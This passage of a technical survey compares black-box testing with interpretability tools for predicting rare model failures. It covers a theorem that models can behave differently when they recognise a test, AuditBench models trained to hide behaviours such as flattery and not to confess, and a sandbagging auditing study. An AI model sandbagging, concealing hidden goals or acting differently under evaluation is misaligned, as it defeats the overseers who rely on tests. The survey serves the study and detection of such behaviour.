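| The same shortcuts without the correction | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

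Even the 95.3% guarantee allows an error rate of 4.7%, about 60 times the actual rate. A tester could get a much tighter estimate by running 10,000 random inputs, but with statistical confidence rather than certainty.

The guarantees weaken because a proof must allow for the worst behaviour of anything it leaves unexplained. Suppose two parts of a calculation each contribute an error between −1 and 1, and in the real model these errors always cancel. A proof that leaves out the cancellation must allow for a total error as low as −2.

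The correction in the table deals with a similar problem. Two terms may depend on the same input number but have their worst values at different values of it. The sum of the two worst values then corresponds to an input that can't exist. The correction separates out most of the shared number's effect, which doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

Small errors can also compound. Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and allowed for the worst way the errors could combine. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. This happened within a single layer, so a model with dozens of layers could be much harder to analyze. Gross and colleagues suggest doing what ARC does, which is to estimate what typically happens instead of guaranteeing the worst case.

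Gross and colleagues repeated the work on 604 more models with different input lengths, but left larger models with feed-forward blocks to future research. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites later papers on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). It presents compact proofs as a way to judge an explanation of a model, because a more accurate explanation should give a tighter guarantee. A guarantee can serve this purpose even if it is too loose for a safety decision.

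### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A tester can also extrapolate from a model's output probabilities without looking at its activations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability, p, as its chance of producing a harmful answer. This chance can be above zero even if the prompt never produces a harmful answer in testing. Small chances add up over many prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, the probability of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

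Their method uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). If Q(n) is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n the theory suggests a straight line:

log(1/n) = a · Q(n) + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger n. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

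Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that ask how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate.

The extreme-value method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

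The method did better at forecasting how many prompts would exceed a given risk. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the bell curve's were off by a factor of at least 2,000.

The probability of one exact sentence doesn't include other wordings of the same instructions. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test, sampling whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a telling keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average. This test comes closer to measuring what a tester wants to know, but sampling each prompt 100 times or more takes a lot of compute.

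They could check extrapolations of up to about three orders of magnitude. They expect the line to extend to the billions of requests that a popular service handles, but have not tested this. Fitting only ten points also makes the forecast sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test set.

### Which inputs an estimate covers

Each of these methods gives a probability for a particular distribution of inputs, and the distributions differ:

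| Method | What it assumes about inputs |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Test prompts come from the same distribution as real requests. |
| Importance sampling | The tester can calculate how likely each prompt is. In the experiments, each token was random and independent of the others. |
| Activation extrapolation | Ordinary prompts from the distribution show the shape of its extremes. The experiments used the same random tokens. |
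| ARC's structural estimates | Inputs follow a standard bell curve. |
| Compact proofs | The distribution is fully specified. In the experiments, every input was equally likely. |
| Extreme-value forecasts | Test prompts come from the same distribution as real requests, and the highest scores follow a straight line. |

The tokens in real prompts depend on one another, and nobody has an exact formula for how likely each prompt is. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second language model to generate prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest collecting them from past use or a small trial release. Neither approach covers attackers who change their prompts in response to the model, because an attacker could send only a prompt that almost never occurs in ordinary use.

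Wu and Hilton propose a way to check a model that might behave well only during tests. The tester would use a distribution of inputs so wide that every possible request has at least a tiny probability, and estimate the chance of a catastrophic output on it. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident, because otherwise random nonsense would cause false alarms.

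Such an estimate could reveal that a dangerous response exists, but it wouldn't give the rate in real use. If the only trigger has a probability of 10⁻¹² under the wide distribution but appears in one in a thousand real requests, the model will fail once in every thousand requests.

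## Measuring what inside access adds to black-box testing

Probes, circuits and describers all take more effort than questioning a model, so a tester needs to know how much they improve predictions of its outputs. The usual argument for the extra effort is that two models can act alike in every behavioural test and differently afterwards, and more such tests can't rule this out.

### Models that pass the same tests

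Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this argument into a theorem. An evaluation covers a finite set of interactions. A model's responses may depend on the conversation and on any cue that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, such as a standard safety preamble. Suppose two models, θ and θ′, respond with the same probabilities to everything in the evaluation but differently to something outside it. Every possible set of test results D then has the same probability for both:

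P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′)

No way of analysing the results can tell the two models apart, and repeating the same tests doesn't help.

The proof is short because the theorem assumes that such a pair of models exists. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result, and it leaves open how often ordinary training produces such pairs. In one toy example, a simulated agent crosses a grid containing deadly lava. Guardrails surround a bridge in every test layout, but in only half of the layouts outside the test. One version of the agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test episodes each, the first version failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. Outside the test, the rates were 0.024% and 48.381%. Santos-Grueiro wrote the rules for both agents, so the example shows that such a gap is possible but doesn't show that it is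 likely.

He also derives a limit on the gap. Let R record whether a run is a test or real use, with equal chances, and let Z be everything the model can observe. The probability of any action can then differ between tests and real use by at most

√(2 · I(Z; R))

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much Z reveals about R. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin flip gives about 0.69 nats. If Z reveals 0.005 nats, the probability of an action can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A tester can therefore reduce this maximum difference without looking inside the model, by making tests harder to tell from real use. But 10 points is a very large difference for a catastrophic action, and I is hard to measure for real requests.

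Inside access avoids the theorem's limit in principle. If two models with the same architecture respond differently to even one input, their weights must differ, so a tester with the weights has information that the test results lack. Activations recorded during the tests may not be enough, because the relevant part of the network could stay inactive until the cue changes. Santos-Grueiro mentions interpretability as a possible solution, but considers how to show that an internal feature reflects dependable behaviour, rather than behaviour specific to the evaluation, an open problem.

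In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) listed predicting behaviour in unseen situations among the field's main goals. They defined understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms, including on arbitrary inputs. A tester who knows the rule a model follows can apply it to an input nobody has tried, whereas a record of past answers helps only if the new input resembles the old ones. However, they accepted that interpretability methods did not yet outperform black-box ones, and they discussed the criticism that researchers often leave out this comparison.

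### When better questions would have been enough

Suppose an auditor asks a model a few vague questions and learns nothing, then uses a sparse autoencoder and discovers that the model is biased against AI regulation. A better question might have revealed the same bias, so this result doesn't show that the autoencoder found something black-box testing couldn't. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. The made-up biographies used to test describers are a clear case, since the fine-tuned models answered most questions about them correctly when asked directly.

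To control for this, Zhong and colleagues built 720 models with known rules and decided how much each model would reveal about its rule. Every model gives a yes-or-no answer based on ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with numbers. In one of the three scenarios, the model uses details such as brand, condition and price to decide whether to buy a car. The other two scenarios are choosing a film and judging whether a request breaks a safety policy.

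For each model, the researchers drew a random decision tree that used one to four of the fields. With a two-field tree, the decision might be to buy used cars under $40,000 and new cars under $60,000. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on 100,000 of the tree's decisions and kept only models that matched their tree more than 95% of the time.

A third of the models also learned to give the true reason for each answer, such as "yes, because condition = Used". Another third learned to give a reason from a different tree, which used none of the real fields. The rest learned only the answers.

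The forecaster receives ten random inputs with the model's answers and must predict the model's answers to 90 others. GPT-5.1 reads the ten examples, along with the output of at most one tool, and writes a rule, which GPT-4.1 then applies to the new inputs. The examples and the basic instructions are the same for every tool. The researchers ask a model for its reasons by starting its reply with the answer it gave and the word "because", then letting it write ten more tokens.

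The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with each figure averaged over 240 models. RelP and gradient attribution score the input fields.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
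| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, with a search over decision trees instead of language models | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model worked better than any white-box tool when the explanations were faithful, but it did more harm than good when they were misleading. With misleading explanations, the forecaster named the false fields in its rules more often than expected by chance. RelP was the best method when explanations were absent or misleading, beating the examples alone by 4.7 points without explanations and 3.7 points with misleading ones.

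Zhong and colleagues say the tools that don't use gradient attribution stay within about one point of the examples alone, but circuit tracing scored 1.7 points below the examples alone when there were no explanations and 2.3 points below when there were faithful ones. The 90% intervals extend about two points either side of each average, but much of that spread arises because some trees are harder than others, which affects every method. Circuit tracing may have done badly because GPT-5.1 struggled to find anything useful in its long output, which the researchers had to cut to about 200,000 tokens.

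The method in the last row of the table weakens the case for RelP. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that disagree with any of the ten examples, and predicts by a vote among the rest. It uses nothing from inside the model, yet it came within 2.6 points of RelP without explanations and within 0.2 points with misleading ones. Its advantage is that it considers only decision trees, and the rule is a decision tree. Someone testing a real model would rarely know the form of the rule, so RelP may still be more useful in practice. But the result shows how much RelP's apparent benefit depends on the black-box method it is compared with.

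RelP's lead also shrank as the forecaster was given more examples. With only three, RelP was about ten points ahead of the examples alone, both without explanations and with misleading ones. Without explanations, RelP raised accuracy on two-field rules from 83.9% to 90.4%, but on the harder four-field rules all the language-model forecasters scored between 56% and 61%.

### Finding the fields that matter

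RelP was much better at identifying the right fields than its accuracy suggests. Zhong and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that are named. Without explanations, RelP raised the score from 61.6% to 78.4%. The forecaster still had to work out thresholds, such as the price at which a decision changes, and ten examples were often too few to do so.

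To explain why other tools helped so little, the researchers analysed the scores that each tool gave to the five two-valued fields in 80 of the car models. They calculated how much of the variation in these scores was explained by the field's identity, how much more by its value, and how much more by whether the rule used it. For RelP, the field's identity explained 3.4% and its use in the rule explained 55.5%. For the logit lens, the figures were 46.8% and 2.3%. The field's value explained 2% or less for both tools.

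The logit lens was therefore mostly detecting what the prompt was about. In a wider analysis of all ten fields, the average logit for "price" was −1.7 when the rule ignored price and −0.9 when the rule used it. For "mpg" (fuel economy), the averages were −10.2 and −9.9. A tester who ranked fields by these logits would put price above fuel economy whichever one the model used.

Autoencoder features did no better than chance at identifying the fields in the rule. The analysis counted a feature towards a field only if the feature's written description mentioned the field, so it could miss features with poor descriptions. The autoencoders were also trained on the original Gemma, and fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents its decisions. The researchers mixed general text into the fine-tuning data to keep the models closer to the original, but this gave no clear improvement.

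Even RelP's scores need some averaging. On one input to a model that bought used cars and rejected new ones, RelP scored condition at 7.85 and price, which did not affect the decision, at 6.82. The forecaster received both the individual scores and their average over ten inputs.

Zhong and colleagues also had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the forecasts. It tested 78 versions, including ones based on attention weights and autoencoder features, and found no new source of information. The best version improved on RelP by only one or two points.

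### A limit on what a tool can add

The most a tool can add depends on what the forecaster already knows. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Zhong and colleagues compare the best possible forecaster that has D, V and X with the best possible one that also has W. They prove that the gain in accuracy is at most

√(I(Y; W | D, V, X) / 2)

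Here *I* is the information the tool adds about the answer beyond what the examples, explanation and input provide. If *I* is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If a faithful explanation already determines the answer, *I* is zero and no tool can improve the forecast.

The proof starts from the best forecaster, which always picks the more likely answer. If "yes" has probability η, this forecaster is right with probability η or 1 − η, whichever is larger. If the tool's output changes the probability of "yes" to η′, the chance of being right increases by at most |η′ − η|. By Pinsker's inequality, this change is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the two forecasts. Averaging over the tool's outputs turns the KL divergence into I and gives the bound.

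The actual gain in accuracy can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose the forecaster gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, and the tool changes this to 0.9 half the time and 0.7 the other half. The tool adds about 0.03 nats of information, so the bound is a gain of about 13 points. But with or without the tool, the forecaster always predicts "yes" and is right 80% of the time. The information would still improve a probability forecast, or help someone who acts only on probabilities above 0.85.

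### What Pando leaves untested

In Pando, the held-out inputs are of the same kind as the ten examples, so the benchmark tests whether a tool helps when black-box evidence is scarce. It doesn't directly test the main argument for inside access, which concerns situations unlike those in the tests.

The design also favours input attribution, because every rule depends on a few clearly labelled fields. A hidden goal may not be tied to any particular part of the prompt. The forecaster can't choose its ten examples, whereas a good tester would pick inputs that distinguish between competing rules.

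Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed on harder audits. This concern is reasonable, but the models are small, the rules are artificial, and light fine-tuning added each rule to a finished model. A tool could fail here and still work on behaviour that a model learned during its original training.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested tools on larger models and a less well-defined problem. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, usually with one additional tool, and submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess described the behaviour.

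With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, a second language model writes a variety of openings, which the tested model continues as plain text outside the chat format. When the agent had to write the openings itself, its success rate stayed at about 35%. Better use of the same access therefore added about 23 points.

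White-box tools helped with only some of the models. They did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On these, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with white-box tools. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools lowered the average by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Steering the models towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour.

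Comparing a white-box tool only with chat can overstate the value of inside access. In one model that criticised proposals to regulate AI, the agent discovered this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with the best black-box tool.

These success rates don't measure false alarms, because a run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. A developer would have to investigate the wrong guesses too. The scoring is generous enough that an agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could succeed on 71% of the models by submitting the same ten every time, without examining any of the models. The agents tested didn't have the list.

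Sheshadri and colleagues also describe Anthropic's 2025 audit of the model that exploits the biases of reward models. Three of the four human teams found its hidden objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out that Anthropic's audit, unlike theirs, included no harmless models that a team could accuse by mistake.

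### False alarms in the sandbagging study

Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which performed worse than they could unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were harmless, but the team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers.

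The table gives the second team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging. In the second phase, the team could also fine-tune a model on a correct answer and see how much its scores improved.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
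| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

A verdict was correct if it put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for a harmless model. By this standard, the team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, it accused all three harmless models of sandbagging and recommended only Cedar for deployment. Taylor and colleagues note that the team probably exaggerated its confidence because of the scoring rule.

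Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that changed nothing. The team had the same Llama model as a trusted reference but expected the tested models to be more capable and found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious.

In the first phase, the team also trained linear probes to detect deception, and for Cedar these were a better guide than the team's verdict in that phase. Cedar's scores were clearly raised across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. But the team had good reasons to distrust the probes. The probes reacted to double negatives and repeated answer options, including in Baobab. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not compared with a larger, more varied set that the researchers used later. The probes on Oak gave no useful signal.

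The study can't show how much the probes added, because one team used them alongside every other method. Five models are also too few to estimate error rates. In an easier practice round, the team correctly cleared all three harmless models, but that result is still consistent, at the 95% level, with a false-alarm rate as high as 63%.

### What a test report should state

A reader can judge the value of inside access only if the report on a test gives enough detail to compare it with the alternatives. It should state:

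- The target. "The final answer is wrong" is a clear target, while "the model is confused" is not. In an audit, the report should say what counts as a correct finding and how many guesses the auditor may make.
- The decoding policy. This includes the temperature, the length limit, the number of runs per prompt and the number format, since any of these can change the labels.
- The data split. The report should give the number of cases used for fitting, for choosing settings and for the final score. It should also say whether closely related cases appear on both sides of a split, and whether the model may have seen the test problems in training.
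- A matched black-box baseline. The baseline should have the same examples and a similar budget, and its designers should put as much work into the prompts as others put into the white-box tool. It should include asking the model directly, in several ways.
- The error rates at the threshold used. The report should give the shares of misses and false alarms, the number of cases behind each, and how common the behaviour is in real use. An AUROC alone isn't enough.
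- The shifts tested. The report should list the changes of subject, language, format or model version, with a separate score for each.
- The cost. This covers labelled examples, computing time for training and for each forecast, staff time, and the level of access to the model.

For example, a hypothetical report might describe a probe that predicts whether one sampled answer to a mathematics problem, at temperature 0.6, will be wrong. The tester fitted the probe on 4,000 problems, chose the threshold on 500 others and scored it on a further 2,000, of which the model failed 200. The probe caught 120 of the failures and wrongly flagged 90 of the 1,800 successes. A classifier that read only the question caught 100 failures, also with 90 false alarms. When the tester translated the problems into French, each method caught 80 failures.

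A developer could see from this report that reading the activations caught 20 more failures in 2,000 English problems and none in French. If the probe took a week to build and the text classifier took an afternoon, the developer could decide whether catching those 20 failures justified the extra time.
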